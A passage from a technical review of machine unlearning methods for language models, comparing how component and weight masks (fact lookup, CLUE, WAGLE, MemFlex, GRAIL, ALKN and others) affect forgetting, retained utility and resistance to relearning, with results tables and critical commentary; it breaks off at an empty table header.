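where g is the neuron's row of the gate matrix and v its row of the up matrix. Training changes the neuron's outgoing weights in proportion to a, changes v in proportion to σ(g·x), and changes g in proportion to the slope of σ at g·x. If unlearning makes g·x strongly negative, all three are close to zero, and relearning has almost nothing to work with. If unlearning instead makes v·x zero, the activation also vanishes, but σ(g·x) does not, so relearning can restore v.

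A neuron that is off still has its outgoing weights, though, and a different input might switch it on again. Sondej and colleagues similarly suspect that ordinary unlearning leaves harmful circuits dormant and therefore out of reach of further unlearning. MUDMAN tries to avoid this by training a copy of the model to recover the knowledge and taking its unlearning gradients from the copy. Sondej and colleagues used only fine-tuning to test whether the knowledge came back, and they call for more work to establish which modules are best. Their result is good evidence that unlearning in gate matrices slows relearning in small models, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

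### Output tracing and fact lookup

Interpretability research offers another way to choose which components to update, by identifying those a model uses to recall a fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) follow earlier studies in dividing recall into two main stages. The first is fact lookup. For the prompt "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", fairly early MLPs add information about the sport to the vector at the athlete's name. In the second stage, which they call attribute extraction, later attention heads and MLPs move that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into the word "golf".

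Output tracing looks for the components that affect the final answer. Causal tracing, the best-known version, runs the model on the normal prompt and on a corrupted one, copies a single component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. A component with a large effect counts as important. Doing this for every component is slow, so attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient:

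change in output ≈ (gradient of the output with respect to the activation) · (normal activation − corrupted activation).

Fact-lookup localisation instead looks for the MLPs that first add the fact to the vector. For athletes, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each athlete's sport from the model's vectors after each layer. They selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly (layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B). General facts do not fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so for these they first found the heads and MLPs that act directly on the answer, then the earlier MLPs that affect the answer through those components.

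### Testing the two approaches

Guo and colleagues used the same three models and tested them on facts from two datasets. One gives the sport of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. The other, CounterFact, contains general facts, and they kept only those that each model already answered correctly. Most tasks were edits, in which training replaces the correct answer with a false one: a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, golf for every player of one sport, or a wrong answer to 16 or 64 general facts. One task was unlearning in the strict sense, with a loss that lowers the probability of the correct sport. Every run also included ordinary training on the other facts and on general text.

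The sets of weights from output tracing, fact lookup and random selection all had the same number of parameters. Two larger controls trained all the MLPs and the whole model. After unlearning every basketball player, accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Weights trained | Basketball players, training prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
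| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Updating only the components selected by attribution patching appeared to remove the answer completely on the prompt used in training. But when the same question was multiple choice, the model still picked the right sport 77 per cent of the time. Updating only the fact-lookup components removed the answer in both formats and gave the highest MMLU score, though only by 1.8 points over updating the whole model.

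Its advantage over the unrestricted controls is smaller than the multiple-choice scores make it look. Guessing among four sports gives 25 per cent, and the whole-model and all-MLP runs ended close to that. A score of 11 per cent means the model avoids the right answer, and that is not more complete forgetting than guessing. The random control is also weak. It failed to forget even on the training prompt, and Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for causal tracing, fact lookup and the whole model, then gave the random components the rate that suited causal tracing.

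Fact lookup outperformed the other choices more clearly in the editing tasks. When the goal was to assign new sports to 16 or 64 athletes, only its edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where it gave the new answer over 40 per cent more often than the others. On CounterFact, it again did best on multiple-choice questions and caused fewer mistaken changes to similar facts. The choice mattered much less when the edit reassigned every player of a sport to golf.

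For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. One athlete's sport does not reveal another's, so any recovery in the second half suggests that the model had kept the knowledge. Models edited through causal tracing recovered as much as 63 per cent of it, and those edited through fact lookup only about 20 per cent. However, the appendix describes four controls (the whole model, all MLPs, random components and random MLPs) as "competitive" with fact lookup. The test therefore shows that causal tracing was a poor way to select components, but provides little evidence that fact lookup was better than random selection. The test was also informative only for this task, because every model completely relearned the original facts when a whole sport had been changed, and no model recovered more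 than 7 per cent on CounterFact.

Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by output tracing, a probe on the early layers could still identify the original sport with a peak accuracy of almost 100 per cent. Probes recovered the least after fact-lookup edits, though in Gemma-2-9B they recovered about as little after training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs. An attack that optimised extra input vectors at the end of the prompt recovered over 60 per cent accuracy in Gemma-2-9B after output-tracing edits, and less than 40 per cent after fact-lookup, whole-model and all-MLP edits.

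### Why tracing the output can miss the fact

Guo and colleagues' explanation is that output tracing tends to find components in the extraction stage, which read a fact out. These components act directly on the answer, and many facts share them, so interfering with any one has a large effect. Fact lookup is spread over several MLPs, each with a smaller effect. If training disables the path from the stored sport to the next word of a sentence, the sport stays in the vector, and the model can reach it by another path when the question is multiple choice. Relearning then only has to repair the first path.

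The evidence that attribution patching misses the lookup stage is strong, but the evidence for causal tracing is mixed. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 50 per cent of the weights in the extraction heads and 60 per cent of those in the extraction MLPs, but only 9 per cent of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30 per cent of the weights in both the extraction heads and the extraction MLPs, and 36 per cent of those in the lookup MLPs, so it did not miss the lookup stage for these facts. On the sports facts, causal tracing favoured later MLPs in Gemma-7B, but in Gemma-2-9B it also selected some early ones.

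An experiment by Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, supports the distinction between forming an answer and reading it out. They inserted internal vectors from a model that could produce the forgotten answer into one that could not, and the second model then gave the answer. The inserted vectors must already have contained it, so the remaining layers only had to read it out. The layer at which the answer was complete varied widely between questions, which is a problem for any method that picks one set of layers for a whole forget set, including fact lookup. Kim and colleagues instead find that layer separately for each input and remove the answer from the vector there.

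Two other papers report that causal measures can guide unlearning well if they are applied only to MLPs. *KUDA* (2026) found that updating layers whose MLPs have a strong causal effect balanced forgetting and utility better than updating layers whose attention has a strong causal effect. Deeper layers had no general advantage. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) applied the same NPO loss to several sets of layers in models that handle both images and text. Only the MLPs with the highest causal ranking combined substantial forgetting with good retention. Middle-ranked MLPs produced too little forgetting, while random and bottom-ranked layers produced it only as retained knowledge collapsed. Attention had a strong peak in causal tracing, but training it caused very little forgetting.

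These results agree with Guo and colleagues about attention but not about tracing. Guo and colleagues also tested causal tracing restricted to MLPs, and they found that relearning reversed the unlearning just as easily. The disagreement may come from the tests used. Both favourable comparisons measured how much a model forgets and retains, whereas tracing did worst in Guo and colleagues' experiments when someone changed the question format or retrained the model.

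### Separating what to forget from what is shared

Even perfectly locating the components behind a fact would not show which of them the model also needs for something else. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish these shared components from the rest by comparing circuits, which are small subsets of the model's components and connections that reproduce its behaviour on some task. CLUE extracts one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, and expresses each as a logical formula. The paper calls the basic units of these circuits neurons, but they are whole components, such as an MLP or one head's query matrix.

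Suppose the forget circuit works if either neuron A or neuron B works, and the retain circuit needs both neurons B and C. Disabling the forget circuit requires changing A and B, but preserving the retain circuit requires leaving B and C alone. This makes A a forget neuron, C a retain neuron and B a conflict neuron. If the forget circuit had needed both A and B, changing A would have been enough, and there would have been no conflict. Real circuits produce formulas too long to work out by hand, so a SAT solver, a standard program for logic problems, finds the assignment with the fewest conflicts.

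CLUE then trains the model in two stages. It first trains only the forget neurons for one epoch, using only the forget loss, which teaches the model to refuse. It then trains the conflict neurons for five epochs on the forget and retain losses together. Everything else stays frozen.

Chen and colleagues tested CLUE on WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and on a set of harmful requests, each with four alternative retain sets. The results below are for cybersecurity, with SST-2, a dataset for classifying text as positive or negative, as the retain set. The WAGLE method scores individual weights.

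| Method | Weights changed | WMDP accuracy | SST-2 accuracy | Average on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.555 | 0.727 | 0.624 |
| Refusal training, all weights | 100% | 0.328 | 0.632 | 0.352 |
| WAGLE | 90% | 0.292 | 0.771 | 0.384 |
| CLUE | 58% | 0.267 | 0.910 | 0.388 |

CLUE produces the most forgetting and changes the fewest weights, but accuracy on unrelated tasks (last column) fell by more than a third, and its advantage over WAGLE there is negligible. The rise on SST-2 shows that five epochs of training on the retain set taught the model that task, not that they preserved what it already knew. Across all the cybersecurity and biosecurity runs, CLUE's average on unrelated tasks was between 0.39 and 0.50, compared with 0.62 for the original model. Using several retain tasks together improved general ability but weakened forgetting, as more components came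 into conflict.

In ablations of CLUE, skipping the forget-neuron stage raised WMDP accuracy by 0.045 and hardly affected anything else. Training all weights in the second stage, instead of only the conflict neurons, lowered SST-2 accuracy by 0.264 and the average on unrelated tasks by 0.053, so freezing the other weights protected retained ability. It is less clear whether the logic matters, because none of these comparisons used a random set of components of the same size.

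CLUE rarely found a clean separation, which may be its most informative result. With SST-2 as the retain set, 3.7 per cent of neurons were forget neurons and 44.2 per cent were conflict neurons. With Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the figures were 15.7 and 32.3 per cent. Nearly all MLPs contained conflict neurons, so for knowledge as broad as cybersecurity, freezing whole components cannot avoid most of the conflict, and unlearning still depends heavily on the retain loss. CLUE also does not track how the circuits change during training. After unlearning with SST-2, the share of conflict neurons fell to 28.0 per cent, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the two circuits becoming more separate.

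### Choosing attention heads and single MLP neurons

Tian and Zhou's ALMPU freezes the model, multiplies each attention head's output by scaling factors, and trains the factors on the forget set with a penalty that keeps most of them small. It selects the heads whose factors change the most, treating them as the most sensitive. In Zephyr-7B, these heads were concentrated in layers 5 to 9, around the layer that RMU uses. But ALMPU doesn't restrict weight updates to the selected heads. It trains the weights with RMU's losses and adds trainable disturbances to the selected heads' outputs, so that the model has to keep forgetting while those outputs vary.

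Before fine-tuning, ALMPU and RMU had similar accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, at 29.9 and 29.1 per cent. After fine-tuning on ten examples from the forget set, accuracy was 33.3 per cent for ALMPU and 48.4 per cent for RMU. After 50 examples it was 57.8 and 63.9 per cent, compared with 64.6 per cent for the original model, so ALMPU delayed recovery but did not prevent it. The choice of heads contributed less than the disturbances. Disturbing every head made the model slightly more robust than disturbing only the selected ones, with 56.9 per cent accuracy after 50 examples, but accuracy before fine-tuning was higher, at 36.1 per cent. Disturbing a random quarter of the heads gave 30.8 per cent before fine-tuning and 61.8 per cent after.

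*Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (Bao, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAPE-Unlearn, which trains only the top tenth of attention heads and hidden MLP neurons and freezes the rest. To rank these modules, the method uses gradients and Fisher information to estimate how much turning each one off would change the loss. A search within each layer then swaps some of the choices to account for interactions between modules. The engineer can choose which forget loss to use.

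The mask's benefit depended on the forget loss. On TOFU's Forget05 task, the mask raised NPO's forget quality from 0.001 to 0.27, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, and model utility from 0.47 to 0.49. With gradient ascent and GradDiff, utility stayed the same and forget quality remained negligible. On WMDP the differences were tiny. With NPO, biosecurity accuracy was 44.5 per cent with the mask and 45.4 without it, and MMLU accuracy was 49.3 per cent with the mask and 49.0 without it. Forgetting through NPO withstood relearning on a fifth of the data when the mask was used, but not when the full model was trained. When the forget loss instead trained the model to prefer "I don't know", forgetting withstood relearning without the mask, and the masked model's forget quality dipped before it recovered. Bao and colleagues looked for layers that were especially important for unlearning and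 found none, which is hard to reconcile with ALMPU's cluster in layers 5 to 9.

They choose whole heads and neurons because they consider selecting single weights inaccurate in a model with billions of weights whose effects depend on one another. But when Sondej and colleagues deleted parts of a small model, removing individual weights worked "dramatically better" than removing neurons, which they took as proof that whole neurons are too coarse a target.

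## Choosing individual weights by their gradients

A mask over single weights can separate forget and retain knowledge within a component used for both. It also takes little compute, because one pass over the forget set gives a gradient entry for every weight, without probes or tracing. The relevant weights may be scattered. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, cite earlier evidence that image classifiers memorise particular examples in parameters spread across the network's layers.

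### SalUn and the size of the forget gradient

The simplest rule looks only at the forget set. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SalUn*, compute the unlearning gradient u once, on the original model, and set the mask entry for weight i to

1 if |uᵢ| ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold t is normally the median of the |uᵢ|, so half of the weights stay trainable and the other half are frozen. The engineer can then use any unlearning loss on the trainable half. SalUn's default is random labelling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set.

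Fan and colleagues designed SalUn for image classifiers and image generators. In one test, a classifier had to forget a random tenth of its training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They compared this classifier with one retrained without those images, using four measures: accuracy on forgotten, retained and test images, and the result of a privacy attack that guesses which images were in the training data. SalUn differed from the retrained classifier by an average of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for random labelling without the mask. Nearly all of this improvement came from the privacy attack, where the difference fell from 24.5 points to 1.5. Accuracy on the forgotten images differed from the retrained classifier's by 2.4 points with both methods.

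The mask did not protect retained knowledge. When the classifier had to forget half of its training images, SalUn's accuracy on the other half fell to 94.3 per cent, against 99.6 without the mask and 100 for the retrained model. SalUn was still closer to the retrained model on average, again because of its results on the privacy attack. The evidence that the choice of weights matters comes mainly from sample pictures. An image generator made to forget aeroplanes with a random mask produced noise in their place, and its pictures of several other classes were worse than SalUn's.

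The four-weight example from earlier shows how a mask like this can do harm. With u = (4, −3, 1, 2), the median size is 2.5, so SalUn trains the first two weights. A plain step on those two achieves 25/30 of the first-order forgetting from a step on all four. But with the retain gradient r = (−2, −1, 3, 0.5), it raises the retain loss by 5η, compared with η when all four weights move. Only the change to the first weight raises the retain loss. Changes to the other three would offset most of that rise, but SalUn freezes two of them.

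Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, working with image classifiers, instead measure a weight's importance by multiplying its size by its gradient. This product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero, whereas the gradient alone gives the effect of a small change. For each forget example, one version of their method finds the channel (a group of weights that together detect one feature) with the largest total, resets it, and repeats until the classifier gets the example wrong. Because this is slow, they also developed a faster method that resets the chosen parameters and then fine-tunes them. It outperformed SalUn across a range of mask sizes. They also found that rules that don't use the forget set, such as training only the deepest layers, gave good forgetting or good accuracy, but not both. However, a score computed only from the forget set still can't reveal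 the conflict in the four-weight example.

### Deriving WAGLE's score

*WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds the retain gradient. It scores each weight by how much it influences forgetting in a model that must also keep its retain loss low, and derives this score in four steps.

1. **Scale the weights.** Give each weight θᵢ a multiplier εᵢ, which equals 1 in the original model. Setting εᵢ to 1.01 enlarges the weight by one per cent, and setting it to 0 deletes it.
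2. **State a two-level problem.** At the lower level, the weights readjust to the multipliers so that the retain loss is as low as possible:

   θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises retain loss(ε⊙θ),

   where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. At the upper level, the influence of the multipliers is the resulting change in the forget loss:

   forget loss(ε⊙θ*(ε)) − forget loss(original weights).
3. **Approximate the change.** For a small change μ in one multiplier, the change in the forget loss is roughly μ times the rate at which the scaled weights move, times the unlearning gradient. That rate has two parts. The direct part is θᵢ, because scaling a weight changes it in proportion to its size. The indirect part is the readjustment, dθ*/dε.
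4. **Simplify the curvature.** The readjustment depends on the Hessian of the retain loss, a matrix of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Jia and colleagues replace the Hessian with a diagonal matrix that has the same number, γ, in every diagonal entry. This assumes that the retain loss curves equally in every weight and that weights don't interact. The readjustment for weight i then becomes −rᵢ/γ.

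After dropping the common factor μ and a much smaller term in μ², the score is

Sᵢ = θᵢ·uᵢ − (1/γ)·rᵢ·uᵢ.

The first term is the weight-times-gradient measure again, which researchers also use to decide which weights to prune from a network. The second term is large where both gradients are large.

The derivation is better as motivation for the score than as proof, so the score's usefulness has to be judged from the experiments. If someone enlarges a weight by one per cent, the lower level can shrink it by the same factor and recover the original model exactly. An exact solution to the two-level problem would therefore give every weight an influence of zero. The score is nonzero only because the approximation leaves out this part of the readjustment and because the original model isn't exactly at a minimum of the retain loss, where r would be zero.

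### What γ and the ranking do to the mask

The constant γ determines which of the two terms dominates. Jia and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶ for TOFU and WMDP. The second term then outweighs the first wherever the retain gradient exceeds a millionth of the weight's own size, so the score is probably close to rᵢ·uᵢ almost everywhere. They used 10⁴ for removing the Harry Potter books and 10⁶ for reducing toxic answers. At those values the second term is negligible unless the retain gradient is at least ten thousand times the size of the weight. The score is then practically θᵢ·uᵢ, and the retain set has almost no effect on the mask.

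They make this choice because γ stands in for the curvature of the retain loss. If the retain set resembles the training data, the model should already be near a minimum, where gradients are small and, by their estimate, so is γ. The TOFU retain set fits this description. For the Harry Potter and toxicity tasks, the retain set was general web text, which they consider less representative, and a large γ worked better. However, this explanation doesn't account for all the settings, because the WMDP retain set also consisted of unrelated text.

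WAGLE then ranks the weights by the magnitude of Sᵢ, trains the top ones with the ordinary forget and retain losses, and freezes the rest. Taking the magnitude discards the sign, which shows whether forgetting and retention conflict. In the four-weight example, the products rᵢ·uᵢ are −8, 3, 3 and 1. With a very small γ, WAGLE would rank the first weight highest, although it is the only one whose change raises the retain loss. A mask that trains three of the four weights would freeze the last. A plain step would then lower the forget loss by 26η and raise the retain loss by 2η, twice the increase without a mask. A sign mask such as MUDMAN's would instead freeze only the first weight, lowering the forget loss by 14η and the retain loss by 7η.

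Jia and colleagues found that the mask must not be too sparse. The best density (the share of weights that stay trainable) varied by loss but was usually between 80 and 95 per cent. WAGLE therefore freezes only 5 to 20 per cent of the model, a much milder restriction than training only three layers or a few MLPs. For a mask with 80 per cent density on TOFU, the trainable weights were most concentrated in the MLPs and the attention value and output matrices, and least in the query and key matrices. Early and middle layers also had more of them. This partly agrees with Sondej and colleagues, who found that query and key matrices were poor targets.

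Freezing a small share of low-scoring weights may help because of the optimiser. In a plain gradient step, a weight with a tiny gradient hardly moves, so freezing it would change little. Jia and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as the others. A mask stops these movements, which may do little for forgetting while disturbing other abilities. None of the experiments tests this explanation.

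### Results for WAGLE

On TOFU's Forget10 task, Jia and colleagues compared WAGLE with training all weights and with a random mask, using three forget losses. One of them, preference optimisation, trains the model to give answers such as "I have no knowledge on that subject". The forgetting score averages four measures, and the utility score averages accuracy and word overlap on retained authors, real authors and world facts.

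| Forget loss | Weights trained | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.245 | 0.904 |
| GradDiff | All | 0.516 | 0.812 |
| GradDiff | Random mask | 0.495 | 0.809 |
| GradDiff | WAGLE | 0.535 | 0.813 |
| NPO | All | 0.958 | 0.562 |
| NPO | Random mask | 0.955 | 0.423 |
| NPO | WAGLE | 0.960 | 0.619 |
| Preference optimisation | All | 0.723 | 0.889 |
| Preference optimisation | Random mask | 0.719 | 0.877 |
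| Preference optimisation | WAGLE | 0.742 | 0.894 |

WAGLE has the highest score in every comparison, but most of the margins are small. With GradDiff, it improves forgetting by 0.018 over full training and 0.039 over the random mask, and utility barely changes. Even the 0.018 gain overstates the effect, because it came from only one of the four forgetting measures. That measure is 1 minus the p-value of a test for a difference between the model's truth ratios on forget and retain questions. It rose from 0.43 with full training to 0.53 with WAGLE, so the average p-value fell from 0.57 to 0.47, and neither p-value is close to statistically significant. Of the other three measures, the error rate and the lack of word overlap on the forget set were slightly worse with WAGLE than with full training, and the privacy measure was the same.

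The utility scores for NPO are better evidence. WAGLE kept 0.057 more utility than full training and 0.196 more than the random mask, at the same level of forgetting. However, a low-rank adapter kept even more utility (0.680) and forgot nearly as much (0.940). Forgetting scores this close to 1 aren't necessarily desirable. The NPO models, with and without WAGLE, produced strings of unreadable characters when asked about a forgotten author, which a retrained model would not do.

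Jia and colleagues also tried masks that selected the weights with the largest magnitudes, or those ranked as important by a standard pruning method. With GradDiff and NPO, these masks preserved most of the model's utility because the model forgot very little. The magnitude mask with GradDiff scored 0.249 for forgetting, about the same as the original model. With preference optimisation, both masks did worse than full training on both measures, and the magnitude mask scored only 0.588 for forgetting and 0.473 for utility. Jia and colleagues conclude that the choice of mask must take the forget set into account. This can't fully explain the results, because the random mask was also chosen without using the forget set, and training with it produced nearly as much forgetting as full training.

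The improvements on WMDP are much larger. These are accuracies for Zephyr-7B in per cent, where lower is better in the first two columns:

| Forget loss | Weights trained | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 63.9 | 44.0 | 58.2 |
| GradDiff | All | 33.9 | 34.8 | 44.6 |
| GradDiff | Low-rank adapter | 30.7 | 33.7 | 43.5 |
| GradDiff | WAGLE | 32.2 | 30.4 | 55.3 |
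| NPO | All | 33.2 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| NPO | Low-rank adapter | 53.1 | 39.6 | 52.5 |
| NPO | WAGLE | 30.2 | 29.2 | 50.3 |

With GradDiff, WAGLE avoided about four fifths of the drop in MMLU that full training caused, and it also forgot somewhat more. With NPO it avoided more than half of the drop, even though full training gave the retain loss four times as much weight as WAGLE did. The WMDP comparison has no random mask. A random mask did not match WAGLE on TOFU, but the effects there were too small to predict how one would perform on WMDP. The full-training baselines were also weak. The first version of RMU, which trained three layers with a different loss, had already beaten every unlearned model in this table on both biosecurity and MMLU.

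WAGLE mainly increased forgetting on the Harry Potter and toxicity tasks, where the large γ makes the score depend almost entirely on the forget set. Word overlap with the books fell to 0.043, compared with 0.074 with full training and 0.165 before unlearning. Average accuracy on general tasks was 0.605, compared with 0.609. Toxicity scores on one set of prompts fell from 0.092 with full training to 0.067, while general accuracy fell from 0.623 to 0.613. Computing the mask took about four minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with thirty minutes for the unlearning itself.

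### MemFlex and the direction of the gradients

FOM-UL, the layer-selection method described earlier, compares the sizes of the forget and retain gradients but not their directions. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the KnowUnDo benchmark and MemFlex, a method that uses both size and direction. MemFlex selects whole modules, but the later GRAIL method applies a related idea to single weights.

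For each forget example, MemFlex replaces the correct answer with a random one and computes the gradient of the ordinary loss. It repeats this five times and averages the results. It then does the same for the retain set. Since both gradients come from training on wrong answers, a similar direction means that the steps which destroy the target knowledge would also destroy the retained knowledge. MemFlex measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and trains a module only if

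cosine < μ and size of the forget gradient > σ.

It freezes every other module. The trained modules combine gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set.

The direction test is lenient. Tian and colleagues set μ between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the model and task, so a module passes if the gradients are more than 16 to 23 degrees apart. Two gradients 30 degrees apart would pass, but they still point in mostly the same direction. The cosines may be high partly because training on random answers pushes the model towards nonsense whichever set the questions come from. The test would then be relative, excluding the modules with the worst overlap without guaranteeing that the others are safe.

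KnowUnDo suits this kind of method because its forget and retain sets concern the same people and books. For a fictitious author, the model should forget the author's email address, home address and parents' names, but still know the author's genre and awards. For a real book, the model should stop writing sequels or revised versions but still be able to review or recommend the book. The table gives the model's error rate on the forget set and its accuracy on the retain set, in per cent. The baseline applies gradient ascent and descent to all modules.

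| Model and task | Baseline: forgotten | Baseline: retained | MemFlex: forgotten | MemFlex: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, privacy | 90.4 | 66.0 | 83.0 | 81.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, copyright | 99.9 | 63.6 | 100.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B, privacy | 95.8 | 57.1 | 89.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B, copyright | 99.9 | 55.6 | 99.3 | 80.3 |

MemFlex retained 16 to 25 points more, but forgot 6 to 7 points less on the privacy tasks and slightly less on copyright. When Tian and colleagues put an ordinary instruction, "You are a helpful assistant", before the questions, the baseline produced nonsense, while MemFlex's retained answers were less affected. MemFlex also produced nonsense on forgotten questions. For example, the model repeated the word "her" when asked how fans could write to one author.

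The choice of modules may not account for all of the difference, because MemFlex trained at six times the baseline's learning rate. A higher rate strengthens both the descent on retained examples and the ascent on forgotten ones, so it could have helped or hurt. Tian and colleagues also didn't train an equal number of randomly selected modules for comparison.

### GRAIL freezes the overlap

Kim and Han (2025), in *GRAIL*, apply the same idea to single weights and to two kinds of knowledge at once. Their model has to forget both the private and the copyrighted material in KnowUnDo in a single run. Within each layer of a low-rank adapter, GRAIL averages the absolute gradient of every weight over each of four sets: forget and retain, for privacy and copyright. It then freezes two groups of weights:

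- those in the top 10 per cent for at least one forget set and at least one retain set;
- those in the top 20 per cent for both retain sets.

All other weights train on ascent and descent as usual. In the four-weight example, suppose GRAIL compared the top half of each gradient by size. The first two weights have the largest forget gradients, and the first and third have the largest retain gradients, so GRAIL would freeze the first weight, as a sign mask would. This choice is correct only by coincidence, because GRAIL compares the sizes of the gradients and ignores their signs. If the first retain entry were 2 instead of −2, forgetting and retention would agree on which way to move that weight, and GRAIL would still freeze it.

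The groups overlap heavily. For the top 10 per cent of weights, Kim and Han report a Jaccard similarity, the number of shared weights divided by the number in either group, of up to 61 per cent between the forget and retain sets of the same domain. With groups of equal size, a similarity of 61 per cent means that about three quarters of the weights most sensitive to the forget set are also among those most sensitive to the retain set. Across domains the similarity still reached 34 per cent, while random groups would have about 5 per cent. Some of this overlap presumably reflects weights that are sensitive to any text, but few weights seem to matter for the forget set alone, which fits with CLUE's finding that conflict neurons greatly outnumber pure forget neurons.

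Freezing either group helped with copyright, but only both together gave a large improvement in privacy. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, in per cent:

| Weights frozen | Privacy forgotten | Privacy retained | Copyright forgotten | Copyright retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 75.2 | 100.0 | 78.1 |
| Forget–retain overlap | 91.1 | 78.7 | 96.5 | 92.2 |
| Overlap of the two retain sets | 94.6 | 72.8 | 98.8 | 89.7 |
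| Both (GRAIL) | 90.7 | 85.3 | 98.8 | 93.9 |

MemFlex scored 94.4 per cent for forgetting and 72.8 for retention on privacy, and 98.2 and 89.0 on copyright. GRAIL's privacy retention was 13 points higher than MemFlex's, but its forgetting was 4 points lower. On Qwen-1.5-7B, GRAIL retained 8 to 9 points more than MemFlex in both domains, with about the same forgetting. GRAIL also did better than MemFlex on general tasks. Its average accuracy on Llama was 42.0 per cent, compared with 38.4 for MemFlex and 43.8 for the original model.

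The experiments don't include a run that freezes the same number of randomly chosen weights. Other settings may also matter about as much as the mask. The run with nothing frozen appears to use the same losses as the ordinary ascent-and-descent baseline in Kim and Han's main comparison, but it retained 75.2 per cent of the privacy knowledge, compared with 59.6 per cent for the baseline. That 15.6-point difference is larger than the 10 points GRAIL's freezing added.

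GRAIL and WAGLE also make nearly opposite choices. With a small γ, WAGLE gives the highest scores to weights where both gradients are large and trains them, while GRAIL freezes those weights. Both methods beat their unmasked baselines. The best rule may depend on the task and on whether the engineer trains an adapter or the full model. Alternatively, much of the benefit may not depend on the rule. Later controlled tests of SalUn, WAGLE and MemFlex examine this possibility.

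### Masks for successive deletion requests

Kim and Han also tried removing the two kinds of knowledge one after the other, without allowing for the overlap. Removing privacy knowledge alone left 74.7 per cent of the retained privacy knowledge intact, and then removing copyright knowledge reduced this to 66.9 per cent. In the opposite order, the model ended with only 47.3 per cent. Anyone who handles erasure requests as they arrive will face this problem repeatedly, and a mask computed once on the original model can't reflect the changes made by earlier requests.

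Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, distinguish two causes of the growing damage. First, each request takes away some utility, and the losses add up. Second, each request partly erases the material of later requests, because such material is often similar, so unlearning it at full strength goes too far. To check the second cause, they used NPO to remove five groups of TOFU authors in turn. Before each later group was removed, the model already gave that group's answers a much lower probability than at the start. For the same amount of forgetting, removing the groups in sequence also reduced utility more per group than removing each one from a fresh copy of the original model.

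Their method, ALKN, doesn't use gradient ascent. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set so that the copy memorises it more strongly, then moves the model the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − 0.8 · (copy's weights − old weights).

The difference in brackets is a task vector. The memorising loss can't fall below zero, so minimising it has a natural stopping point, unlike gradient ascent. ALKN adds three refinements to the fine-tuning.

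One is a changing mask. Every weight has a running score, which starts at zero for each request. Let g be the gradient of the memorising loss and r the retain gradient, measured at the start of the request. After each step, the score of weight i changes by

λ·gᵢ·rᵢ − μ·Mᵢ,

where λ is the 0.8 above, μ is a positive constant, and Mᵢ is 1 if an earlier request's mask included the weight and 0 otherwise. The last term steers each request towards weights that earlier ones left alone. ALKN trains only the weights with the highest scores. All weights are trainable at the start of a request, and the share falls gradually to 30 per cent by the end. Weights of little importance therefore get a few small updates before they freeze, while no small group has to absorb the whole change. Because the scores build up over many batches, one unusual batch has little effect on the mask.

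The second refinement is a lower learning rate for weights that earlier requests used. The third scales each token's loss by σ(10·(p − 1)), where p is the probability the model gave the token before the request. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A token with probability 1 gets a factor of 0.5, one with probability 0.9 gets 0.27, and one with probability 0.5 gets less than 0.01, so tokens that the model has already half forgotten contribute little to ALKN's updates.

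The published formula for the mask appears to have the wrong sign. It favours weights where g and r have the same sign, but ALKN subtracts the fine-tuning, so the final change to those weights raises the retain loss. The formula would be right if the model moved in the direction of the fine-tuning. In the four-weight example with gradient ascent, g is −u, or (−4, 3, −1, −2), and the products gᵢ·rᵢ are 8, −3, −3 and −1, so the formula would favour the first weight, the only harmful one. The derivation in the appendix drops a minus sign, and restoring it reverses the preference. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the mask's benefit must come from something other than matching the two gradients, such as training fewer weights or using different ones for each request.

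Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested ALKN on Phi-1.5, a model with about a billion parameters, using five unlearning requests that each covered four TOFU authors. The original model had a utility of 0.524. They consider forgetting sufficient when word overlap on the forgotten answers is about 0.35.

| Method | Utility after request 1 | After request 3 | After request 5 | Overlap on forgotten answers, request 5 |
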